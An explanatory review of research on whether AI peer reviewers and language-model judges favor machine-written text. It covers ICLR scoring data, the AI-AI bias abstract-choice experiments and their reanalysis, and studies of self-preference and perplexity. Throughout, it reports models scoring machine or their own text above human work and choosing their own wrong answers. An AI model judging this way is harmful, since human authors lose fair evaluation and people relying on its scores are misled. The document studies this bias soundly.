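# Whether AI reviewers favor machine-written papers over human-written ones

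## AI reviewers, machine-written papers and three possible causes of a score gap

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a conference or journal publishes them. Authors now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to polish, rewrite or draft papers, and other people use them to review papers. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns a review and a score without a human deciding the score.

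Researchers disagree about whether AI reviewers score machine-written papers higher than they deserve. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers rated model-written papers above human-written ones. It also cites a study of real conference reviews in which an apparent leniency toward AI-assisted papers disappeared once the analysis controlled for paper quality. These findings can both be true, because a gap in scores can have more than one cause.

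### How a paper gets its score

Much of the evidence comes from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large yearly machine learning conference that makes its reviews and scores public. Authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. Each paper goes to several reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 submissions from the 2026 conference, which had 3.8 reviews each on average. Under ICLR's guide for that year, a reviewer summarizes the paper's claimed contributions, lists its strengths and weaknesses, recommends acceptance or rejection, and asks the authors questions. The authors reply and may revise the paper. Reviewers then discuss it and can change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, collects the final recommendations and may call a meeting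 about borderline cases.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that scores in ICLR's data for 2017 to 2025 are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The 2026 form has six steps: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it. ICLR accepted only 27.4% of its 2026 submissions, so no average score guarantees acceptance, but a paper can get in with an average below 6. In the Fichtl group's sample, accepted papers averaged 5.18 and rejected ones 3.65. The gap is about 1.5 points, so an AI reviewer that adds one point for the wrong reason could change many decisions.

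A language model needs little more than the paper and the review form to act as a reviewer. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) told three models to act as ICLR 2026 reviewers and pasted the conference's guidance into the prompt. Each model had to give a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, a rating (one of the six permitted numbers) and a confidence level from 1 to 5. To keep the models from looking up the outcome, the researchers removed any trace of the decision from the PDFs and switched off web search. Fichtl's group had the models write the fields one after another, with the earlier ones in view, while Leysen and colleagues asked in some runs for only the ratings. Their 23,652 reviews cost about 5.8 cents each at list prices.

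An AI reviewer of this sort performs only the first step of the review process. No author replies to it, and no area chair weighs its score against others. Its reviews also differ from AI-assisted reviews, which human reviewers submit and which contain some model-written text. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits such help within limits, but reviewers who use it must disclose it and also submit their own original assessment. Evidence about AI-assisted reviews therefore concerns scores for which a human was at least nominally responsible.

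### Degrees of machine writing

A machine-rewritten paper is a human's paper that a model has edited. The model may only correct the grammar and smooth the sentences, or it may reword whole sections without changing the methods or results. A machine-written paper is one whose full text a model drafted, and the research behind it may be human, automated or invented. An AI scientist system is software that takes a paper from idea to manuscript with little or no human work.

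Nearly all papers now involve some AI help. Leysen's group read the AI-use statements of 160 submissions to ICLR 2027, which requires them, and sorted 159 by the most AI had done. In 61 papers, it had helped only with writing and similar chores. In 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 with the research itself, through ideas, analysis or feedback on the design. In the remaining 24, it had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. No statement said that AI had not been used. A year earlier, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements in only 64% of submissions, and the tasks disclosed most often were polishing text and editing code.

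Fully machine-written text was much rarer, at least in that earlier year. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions had more than half AI content and that very few were entirely AI-written. These figures describe the text and don't measure who did the research. An AI agent may run every experiment for a paper that a human writes, or a model may draft the full text of a study that humans carried out. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results, but only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper or editing it for readability.

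Results for one degree of machine writing do not carry over to another, because the comparison changes. When a model rewrites a human's paper, the research stays the same, so a change in score comes from the wording, provided the model did not alter a claim. A paper that a model drafted from scratch often has no human-written version to compare it with. If it outscores a human-written paper on the same topic, the cause may be the prose, the research, or both. Papers from AI scientist systems may differ from human ones in their choice of question and number of experiments, and controlling for wording does not remove those differences. Conversely, a reviewer that does not respond to light polishing may still respond to a text written entirely by a model.

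### Leniency and favoritism

An AI reviewer that gives a 7 to a machine-written paper, where human reviewers give it a 5, looks partial to machines. It may just be generous to everyone. Leniency is a habit of scoring higher than human reviewers do, whoever wrote the paper. Favoritism is the extra that machine-written papers receive on top of that. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Reviewer | Human-written paper | Machine-written paper |
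|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 6 | 5 |
| AI reviewer with leniency only | 7 | 6 |
| AI reviewer with leniency and favoritism | 7 | 7 |

Favoritism is the AI score minus the human score for the machine-written paper, minus the same difference for the human-written paper. In the middle row, it is (6 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 0 points. In the bottom row, it is (7 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 1 point.

The calculation assumes that an AI reviewer is equally lenient toward strong and weak papers, but real ones are not. Fichtl and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored accepted papers 2.11 points above the human average and rejected papers 2.76 points above it. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave almost exactly 8 to both groups, which was 2.82 points above the human average for accepted papers and 4.38 above it for rejected ones. Giving weak papers nearly the same score as strong ones is called rating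 compression. If a study compared human-written papers like the accepted ones with machine-written papers like the rejected ones, Llama would appear to favor the machine-written papers by 1.56 points even if authorship had no effect on its scores. The bottom row of the table is therefore evidence of favoritism only if the same reviewer would give a 6 to a *human-written* paper that humans score at 5.

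The scores in the human row may also be biased. If human reviewers recognize machine-written prose and mark it down for that reason, their score of 5 is too low, and an impartial AI reviewer will seem to favor machine-written papers by comparison.

### Three causes and what each predicts

If an AI reviewer scores machine-written papers higher than human-written ones, even after adjusting for its general leniency, there are three possible causes. The first is familiarity, meaning how predictable a text is to the model, which researchers measure by perplexity (lower perplexity means more predictable text). The model may rate a text higher because it resembles what the model would have written. The second is polish, meaning fluent, uniform and correct prose, regardless of the quality of the research. The third is that the machine-written papers may be better, and the human scores used for comparison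 did not reflect this.

These causes would lead to different results in three tests. The first varies which model writes the papers and which reviews them. The second changes only a paper's wording. In the third, human experts judge the papers without knowing who wrote them.

| Cause of the gap | Does it grow when reviewer and writer are the same model? | Does it survive when only the wording changes? | Do blind human experts share it? |
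|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Polish | No | Yes | Partly |
| Real quality | No | No | Yes |

The entries are tendencies. Models that learned from much the same text may find each other's prose predictable, not just their own. Familiarity would then produce mostly a shared preference for machine prose, whichever model wrote it, and only a little own-model preference. To separate the two, an experiment needs at least two writing models and two reviewing models, with each reviewer scoring papers from each writer. With only one writing model, a reviewer that favors its own prose looks the same as one with an unusually strong preference for machine prose in general.

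Polish is rated "partly" because human reviewers also care about it, and are supposed to. Under ICLR's guide, reviewers consider whether a submission is clear, and the guide's sample rejection for new reviewers gives "imprecise and unpolished" as one of four grounds. Giving some credit for good prose is therefore part of the job, but it becomes a fault when the prose makes up for weak research. AI reviewers also differ in the prose they reward. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewriting papers in a more confident tone raised their scores with some models and lowered them with others.

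The test with blind experts is limited by how inconsistently experts judge any single paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because of this inconsistency, only averages over many papers can show whether the experts' scores also have a gap.

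More than one cause can contribute to the same gap. Suppose an AI reviewer gives a human-written paper a 5 and a machine-written paper on the same topic a 6.5. The reviewing model then rewrites the human's paper and gives the new version a 6. One point of the gap comes from the wording, and the other half point presumably comes from the content. If a different model scores the rewrite only 0.7 higher than the original, and blind experts score it 0.4 higher, then 0.4 of the wording effect is polish that people also value, 0.3 is a preference that the two models share but people don't, and 0.3 is own-model preference. This subtraction assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. The causes can also offset each other. A paper with thin results in perfect prose may get the same score as a sound paper in clumsy prose, and a study that found no gap there would have missed two opposite effects.

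### How good AI reviewers are in 2026

The case for AI reviewers is strongest when the task is to write useful criticism. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared 134 reviews that well-paid outside experts had written on 124 draft papers with reviews of the same drafts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the AI reviews better by wide margins in every area. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Two results address the suspicion that GPT-5.5 simply preferred model-written text. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the advantage also held when the human reviews were in AI style. Erz (2026), in *Gary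 King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the objections that the papers were mostly quantitative and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' fields.

The results were more mixed in the study by Kim's group, in which 45 specialist scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Yet the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, the reverse of King and Worthington's result. Differences in models and fields may fully explain this reversal. But the AI errors often came from a weak grasp of a subfield's conventions, and King and Worthington, who counted errors by checking each claim against the manuscript, could have missed such mistakes.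 Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms overlapped by 21% between two AI reviewers and 3% between two humans. If AI reviewers also share preferences, adding more of them to a panel will not average those preferences out.

AI reviewers are weaker at scoring papers than at criticizing them. In the comparison by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, which covered 300 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rated accepted papers above rejected ones. None of them separated the papers that the conference chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters, whereas the median human scores were 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This test unfairly favors the human scores, since they fed into the conference's decisions. Still, the models give good papers similar scores, so a small bonus for style would change the ranking most among those papers.

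Newer models differ widely in how high they score. Leysen's group gave several AI reviewers 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, each with a statement that its authors had used no AI. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an average score of 3.95, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 8.08. That difference is four times the favoritism in the invented table, so a study that used one model to review human-written papers and another to review machine-written ones could find a large bias in either direction where none existed.

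## Models choosing between human and machine abstracts of the same paper

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, gave a language model two descriptions of the same item, one written by a human and one by a model, and made it pick one. Leniency cannot produce a preference here because the model has to reject one description, and neither can a difference in the research, because both descriptions refer to the same paper. The preprint covered 100 scientific papers and 109 products from a shopping website. A larger version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in PNAS. It added 250 film plot summaries and used the same five models as writers and as choosers.

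### How the models chose

The papers came from a collection released in 2019, before language models could draft a usable abstract, so the research, the papers and their original abstracts were all human work. The researchers gave a model the full text of each paper without its abstract and told it to write a new one. They also asked for roughly the original's word count, because models tended to write abstracts two or three times as long.

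The choosing model then received both abstracts, with nothing to indicate who had written them. The prompt presented them as abstracts of two papers in the same field and asked which paper would be more appropriate for a literature review that had room for only one. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Answers that made no clear choice did not count.

In the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose its own abstracts over the human ones 77% of the time, and those of the older GPT-3.5 60% of the time. Two open models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral, chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than GPT-4 did, at 82% each. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-4B, chose them 52% of the time, barely above chance. In the final PNAS version, models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and GPT-3.5's 60%. These figures are historical, since all of the models date from 2023 and 2024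 and are far weaker than current ones.

### What human readers chose

A model that picks the machine-written abstract makes a mistake only if that abstract is no better than the human one. The researchers therefore gave the same kind of pairs to research assistants, who did not know which text came from a model. The published results for the two writing models with a human comparison were as follows:

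| Machine-written text | Humans chose it | Models chose it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

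People and models disagreed about which product descriptions were better, but both preferred GPT-4's abstracts, the models more strongly. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues therefore concluded that the models discriminated against humans in the product experiment, but called the paper experiment inconclusive because models might write better abstracts than researchers do. They also pointed out that style is a more legitimate clue for papers, since an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, while an advertisement's prose reveals little about the product.

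The PNAS version reaches a firmer conclusion, finding "strong evidence" of bias across the three experiments taken together. In it, Laurito and colleagues treat the human preference as a plausible upper limit on what real quality can explain and count anything above it as bias. The human figures for abstracts had hardly changed, from 60% to 61% for GPT-4's and from 46% to 49% for GPT-3.5's. The conclusion therefore changed more because of this way of interpreting the gap between model and human preferences, and because the paper pooled abstracts with products, than because of anything new about abstracts.

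The gap for abstracts is also smaller than it looks, because the human and model percentages treat undecided answers differently. In the preprint, the human assistants made 279 judgments on GPT-4's abstracts. They chose the machine version 167 times and the human version 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The 60% figure is 167 out of 279, so it counts undecided answers, while the model percentages leave out unclear choices. If undecided answers are left out of the human percentages too, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstracts 65% of the time and GPT-3.5's 53% of the time. The gap between GPT-4 and the humans then shrinks from 17 points to about 12 for GPT-4's own abstracts, and from 14 to about 7 for GPT-3.5's. The published human percentages are close to the preprint's and presumably count undecided answers the same way.

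A 12-point gap is hard to measure precisely with so few readers. The PNAS version used 13 assistants, six for each dataset. Sampling error alone would be about six points in either direction even if the 255 decisive judgments on GPT-4's abstracts were independent, and they are not, because the same six people made them. The researchers describe the human test as small and preliminary.

The researchers recruited the human readers, assistants of diverse backgrounds, through an online job board. They can tell whether an abstract is clear, but they may miss a claim that a specialist would find vague or overstated. Specialists might like machine abstracts less, which would widen the gap between human and model preferences. Or a capable model might detect real strengths that a lay reader overlooks, in which case the human preference would not be an upper limit on quality.

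### The exchange in PNAS

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal, raised the same weakness. Nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they might be responding to surface style rather than authorship. Human text, especially by amateurs, might also be less polished even when its substance is equal, in which case part of the measured bias would be a real difference in quality. Yu called for comparisons with expert-written text and more diverse human judges, and also asked whether the remedy should be to correct the models or to give more people access to AI writing help.

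In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that the abstracts were already expert-written, since academics put considerable effort into them. This answers the concern about amateur writing, at least for papers. On quality, they restated that they define the bias as how much more the models prefer machine text than humans do. They conceded that this works only if one takes the research assistants' opinions as the ground truth, and agreed that larger human studies were needed.

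Kulveit and colleagues largely accepted Yu's description of the role of authorship, in which the models may be reacting to regularities of AI style, with a "halo effect" that carries over from the prose to the thing described. They argued that this is still a defect, because style is poor evidence that one product or paper is better than another. Their argument is stronger for products than for papers, since an abstract is a sample of the paper's prose, as they had noted earlier. But in this experiment both abstracts belonged to the same paper, so anything a model inferred about the research from the difference in style was wrong.

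### Own text or any machine text

According to the preprint's subtitle, models "favor their own generated content", which can mean text from the same model or text from language models in general. Only the first kind of bias would let an author gain by guessing which model will review the paper, or let a conference reduce the problem by mixing reviewer models.

A chooser's high rate for its own text does not settle the matter, as the preprint's figures for OpenAI's two models show:

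| Abstracts written by | GPT-4 chose them over human ones | GPT-3.5 chose them over human ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 52% |

These results show no sign that GPT-4 favored abstracts because it had written them. GPT-4 chose machine-written abstracts more often than GPT-3.5 did, whichever model had written them. The rates were 77% to 70% for abstracts by GPT-4 and 60% to 52% for abstracts by GPT-3.5. Both models also chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than GPT-3.5's. Together, these two tendencies account for how often GPT-4 chose its own abstracts.

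Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this reasoning to the PNAS experiment, where each of five models chose between human text and text by each of the five. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each dataset, the results fill a table of 25 cells. Żatuchin rebuilt all 75 cells from the counts that the original team had made public, matched every one to its published value, and fitted this model to each table:

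yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

yᵢⱼ is the share of valid choices in which chooser j preferred writer i's text to the human text, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to all choosers, and bⱼ is how strongly chooser j leans toward machine text by any writer. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so the own-model preference γ (gamma) is the extra share a model gives its own text after accounting for aᵢ and bⱼ. The term eᵢⱼ is noise.

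In a complete table, the estimate of γ is the mean of the diagonal cells, where a model judges its own text, minus the mean of the other cells. Each writer and each chooser appears once on the diagonal and equally often off it (four times each, with five models). Both means therefore contain μ, the average a and the average b, but only the diagonal mean also contains γ, so subtracting leaves γ. In the small table above, the diagonal mean is (77 + 52) / 2 = 64.5 and the off-diagonal mean is (70 + 60) / 2 = 65, so the own-model preference is −0.5 percentage points.

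The full table for abstracts gives almost the same answer. The five diagonal cells average 0.605 and the other twenty 0.615, so γ is −0.010, or one percentage point in the wrong direction for self-favoritism. Only one of the five models was the keenest chooser of its own abstracts, which is what chance would produce. The results for all datasets were:

| Dataset | γ | 95% interval | p | Smallest effect the design could reliably detect |
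|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Products | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Films | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three pooled | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If it makes no difference whether a model is judging its own text, it should not matter which chooser is labeled as the "self" of each writer. There are 120 ways to assign these labels to the five choosers. Żatuchin recomputed γ for each labeling and counted how many gave a value at least as large as the true labeling. About three in four did for abstracts, and 17 of the 120 did for the pooled data.

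The null result doesn't rule out a small own-model preference. The last column of the table gives the preference that the test would detect in 80% of simulated repetitions, which is 4.6 percentage points for abstracts and 3.4 for the pooled data. The models could still favor their own text by two or three points without this experiment detecting it, but that effect would be much smaller than the 17-point difference between models and humans on GPT-4's abstracts.

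Films are the weakest part of this null result. An analysis that treats all 21,828 choices as independent finds a highly significant own-model preference in the pooled data, because of the film choices. Żatuchin rejects that analysis because the film cells vary about seven times more than independent choices would. Some of this instability appears in repeated runs, where the share for GPT-3.5 choosing among GPT-4's film summaries moved from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70, while its number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 142. The result for abstracts does not depend on which analysis is used. The abstract cells vary about as much as independent choices would, and the analysis that treats choices as independent also gives a slightly negative estimate for them.

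Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses in the paper that whether models share the same preferences or each have their own matters to that business. But his calculation uses only the original team's public counts, and anyone can recompute the estimate for abstracts, which is a difference between two averages.

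### The habit of choosing by position

Many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick the first (or second) text regardless of content. This bias was moderate for abstracts in the PNAS experiment, where models chose the first abstract between 40% (Qwen2.5) and 58% (Llama 3.1) of the time. For products, Llama 3.1 chose the first text 73% of the time.

Showing each pair in both orders stops position bias from favoring either kind of text, but the bias still pulls the share of machine texts chosen toward 50%. The experiment may therefore understate how much the models preferred machine text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and, in the other 20% of cases, picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Because the machine text comes first in half of the pairs, the observed share is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%,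 even though the model picks the machine text 90% of the time when it chooses by content.

Position bias could also distort γ, but only if models chose by position at a different rate when judging their own text. This seems to have happened with Llama 3.1, which chose by position for 72% of its own product descriptions and 26% of the other models'. As a result, its rate for its own text was almost 20 points below its average rate for the rest. When Żatuchin kept only the products on which Llama chose the same text in both orders, its rate for its own text was 2 points higher than for the rest. Mixtral had the opposite pattern. Its apparent 12-point preference for its own product descriptions fell to almost zero in the same check.

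The public data allow this comparison for four sets of runs. In these, position decided 42% of choices when the machine text came from the judging model and 41% when it came from another model. Removing those choices changed the average own-model difference from −2.6 points to −2.5. Only one of the four sets used abstracts (GPT-4's), so this is limited evidence about papers. In that set, the own-model difference was also slightly negative after removing the choices decided by position.

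### A task in which models did favor their own text

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has a similar table from a different task, and there the diagonal does stand out. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) answered factual questions using two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one of the two led to the right answer. The models mostly followed the machine-written passage, even when the Wikipedia passage was the correct one. The measure was (G − R) / (G + R), where G is the share of answers that matched the generated passage and R is the share that matched the retrieved (Wikipedia) passage.

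Żatuchin applied the same formula to this table and found a γ of +0.148, with a p-value of 0.042, the lowest possible for a table of four models. Because γ runs from −1 to 1, this corresponds to roughly 7 percentage points in the share of choices, an effect the abstracts experiment would probably have detected. But when the calculation included a separate term for model family, the two Llama models favored each other's passages almost as much as their own, and so did the two GPT models.

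Żatuchin attributes the difference between the two experiments to the model's existing beliefs. A passage that a model writes to answer a question restates those beliefs, so the model may follow the passage because it agrees with the content. The human and machine abstracts, by contrast, report the same paper.

Results in the earlier study count against this explanation. Tan and colleagues repeated their test on questions where neither passage agreed with the answer the model gave without any passage. The preference for machine-written passages remained, and it was still stronger when the model had written the passage itself. For GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2, this difference (diagonal minus off-diagonal) was 0.13 before the restriction and 0.115 after it. On a second set of questions, it was 0.11 both times.

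The two studies also differ in how they chose their test material, which may matter more. In the question-answering study, the researchers kept only the questions on which exactly one passage gave the right answer for a given pair of writer and reader, so each pair had its own set of questions. The cells of that table therefore compare different material, and a high diagonal may partly reflect which questions were kept. In the PNAS experiment, every cell for abstracts used the same 93 papers (seven of the 100 are missing from the public runs). This makes the result for abstracts easier to interpret, but the question-answering result is still a reason not to assume that own-model preference is absent from every task.

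### From choosing an abstract to scoring a paper

The models preferred machine-written abstracts regardless of which model was choosing, even when both abstracts described the same research, and human readers partly shared this preference. Either polish or a familiarity shared by the models could explain this pattern. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin cites, found that models give higher scores to predictable text whoever wrote it, whereas Panickssery and colleagues linked the preference to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. The abstracts experiment did not measure predictability, so its results cannot show whether polish or shared familiarity is responsible.

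The differences between writers suggest that polish explains at least part of the effect. The choosing models picked the machine abstract about 61% of the time on average across all five writers, but 78% of the time when GPT-4 wrote it. A general preference for machine-sounding text would probably help all five writers about equally. The human assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to GPT-3.5's, by 12 points, compared with 18 points for the choosing models. There is no human comparison for the three open models' abstracts, so it is unknown whether the choosing models' weaker preference for those was above or below what people's would have been.

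These percentages can't be converted into review scores. A model that finds the machine abstract slightly better every time will choose it 100% of the time, while a model with a strong but less consistent preference may choose it less often. Because both abstracts describe the same paper, the models have little except the prose to compare. An AI reviewer at a conference also reads the methods and results, and it scores one submission at a time. Its preference for one style of abstract could change the score by a full point or have almost no effect compared with larger differences in content.

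The models that wrote the machine abstracts and chose between the two versions were all released by 2024, and current models may write and judge abstracts differently. Many authors also now use AI to help them write, so a new version of the experiment would have to make sure that its human abstracts were written without AI.

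## Whether a model prefers its own writing because it is familiar

Most research on whether models prefer their own writing, and whether familiarity is the reason, has used chatbot answers or news summaries instead of papers. In this research, a judge is a language model that compares or scores texts of any kind, and self-preference is its tendency to favor its own output. Self-preference is a broader term than own-model preference because it includes judges that favor their own text over a human's only because they favor all machine-written text.

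### Measuring familiarity

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking a word and repeating the process. (The actual units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) A model can also go through a finished text and calculate the probability it would have given each word. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

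N is the number of words, and p(wᵢ | earlier words) is the probability of word i given the words before it. In this invented example, a model reads two sentences of four words each:

| Sentence | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method works well | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| The method performs admirably | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |

For the first sentence, the natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.69, −1.61, −0.92 and −1.39. They average −1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.2. The second sentence has a perplexity of 10, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. Both sentences make much the same claim, but the second has a higher perplexity because the model gave the word "admirably" a low probability.

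A model's own text is usually predictable to that model (it has low perplexity), because the model generated it from words it assigned high probability. The familiarity explanation adds that a judge scores predictable text higher. This second claim needs evidence, because predictable text, such as a cliché, is not necessarily good.

A rival explanation is that the judge recognizes a text as its own and favors it for that reason. Recognition would help only the judge's own text, whereas familiarity would help any text that is predictable to the judge, even if another model or a person wrote it.

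### Recognition and familiarity in the 2024 studies

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models recognize and prefer their own news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 1,000 articles from each of two collections that also contained human-written summaries. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one of them its own, choosing the better one in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a trained version recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship.

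The researchers suspected that recognition caused the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. Both measures may therefore have a common cause, such as confidence. The recognition training made the models more decisive in their comparisons, which could push both scores away from 50%. The study also had no human ratings of the summaries, so a model may have preferred its own because they were better. All three models showed their strongest preference when the alternative was human-written, which is consistent with a shared preference for machine-written text.

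In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used human votes on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. For each model acting as a judge, they calculated how often it agreed with the voters when its own answer had won, and subtracted how often it agreed when its own answer had lost. GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where its answer had won (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where it had lost (42.4%), a bias of 0.52. This was the highest of the eight models tested, three of which had slightly negative values.

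GPT-4's figure probably overstates its bias. Its answers won 88% of these comparisons, and the few they lost may include many where the two answers were about equally good, so even an impartial judge would often disagree with the voters. In one example, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while the voters preferred GPT-3.5's plain list.

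To test whether familiarity explains the preference, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters' in each group. Four of six judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did, and to a similar degree whether or not one of the answers was their own, as would be expected if familiarity were the cause. Newer Llama models also favored predictable answers more than the voters did. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so the evidence for familiarity does not include it.

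Wataoka and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from training, which lowers a model's perplexity first on a large body of text and then on conversations chosen to match human preferences. An answer with high perplexity is therefore unlike most of the model's training data, and may concern a subject the model handles poorly.

### When a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved

A judge may favor its own answer simply because that answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at pairs where only one answer was correct.

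When the strongest judges chose their own answers, they were mostly right to do so. When the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because such cases were rare.

If a machine-written paper contains a mistake that the AI reviewer would also make, the reviewer may miss it. This shared error would then make the paper's score too high, even if the prose did not influence the reviewer.

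Open-ended questions, like most writing, have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three other models as the standard. It measures bias as the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers minus the share the three models award to them. In one pairing, Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers, giving them 52.3% of the wins when the three models gave them 54.5%. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with those of its opponent, a Llama model that gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, would have suggested mild self-preference.

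The team also tested whether style was responsible. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The bias fell in all four of the cases they describe:

| Judge | Bias before rewriting | Bias after rewriting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
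| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |

Wording therefore accounts for a good part of the bias, though the larger models had little bias to remove. The remaining bias may come from the content of the answers. If wording has a similar effect on reviews of papers, an AI reviewer should respond most to rewrites by its own model. The rewriting experiments described later found larger gains from GPT reviewers after GPT rewriting.

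This method cannot detect a preference that the judge shares with the three outside models. If they all overrate the same kind of text, the subtraction removes that error along with the real quality. The researchers compared the outside models with human annotators on 100 pairs and found 74% agreement. But both answers in each pair were machine-written, so the check could not show whether the outside models preferred machine-written text to human text.

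### Checking the measurement itself

A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better will sometimes choose its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the apparent self-preference this could explain. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and repeated the measurement. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

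| Task and judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| News summaries, GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| News summaries, GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | −22.2 points |

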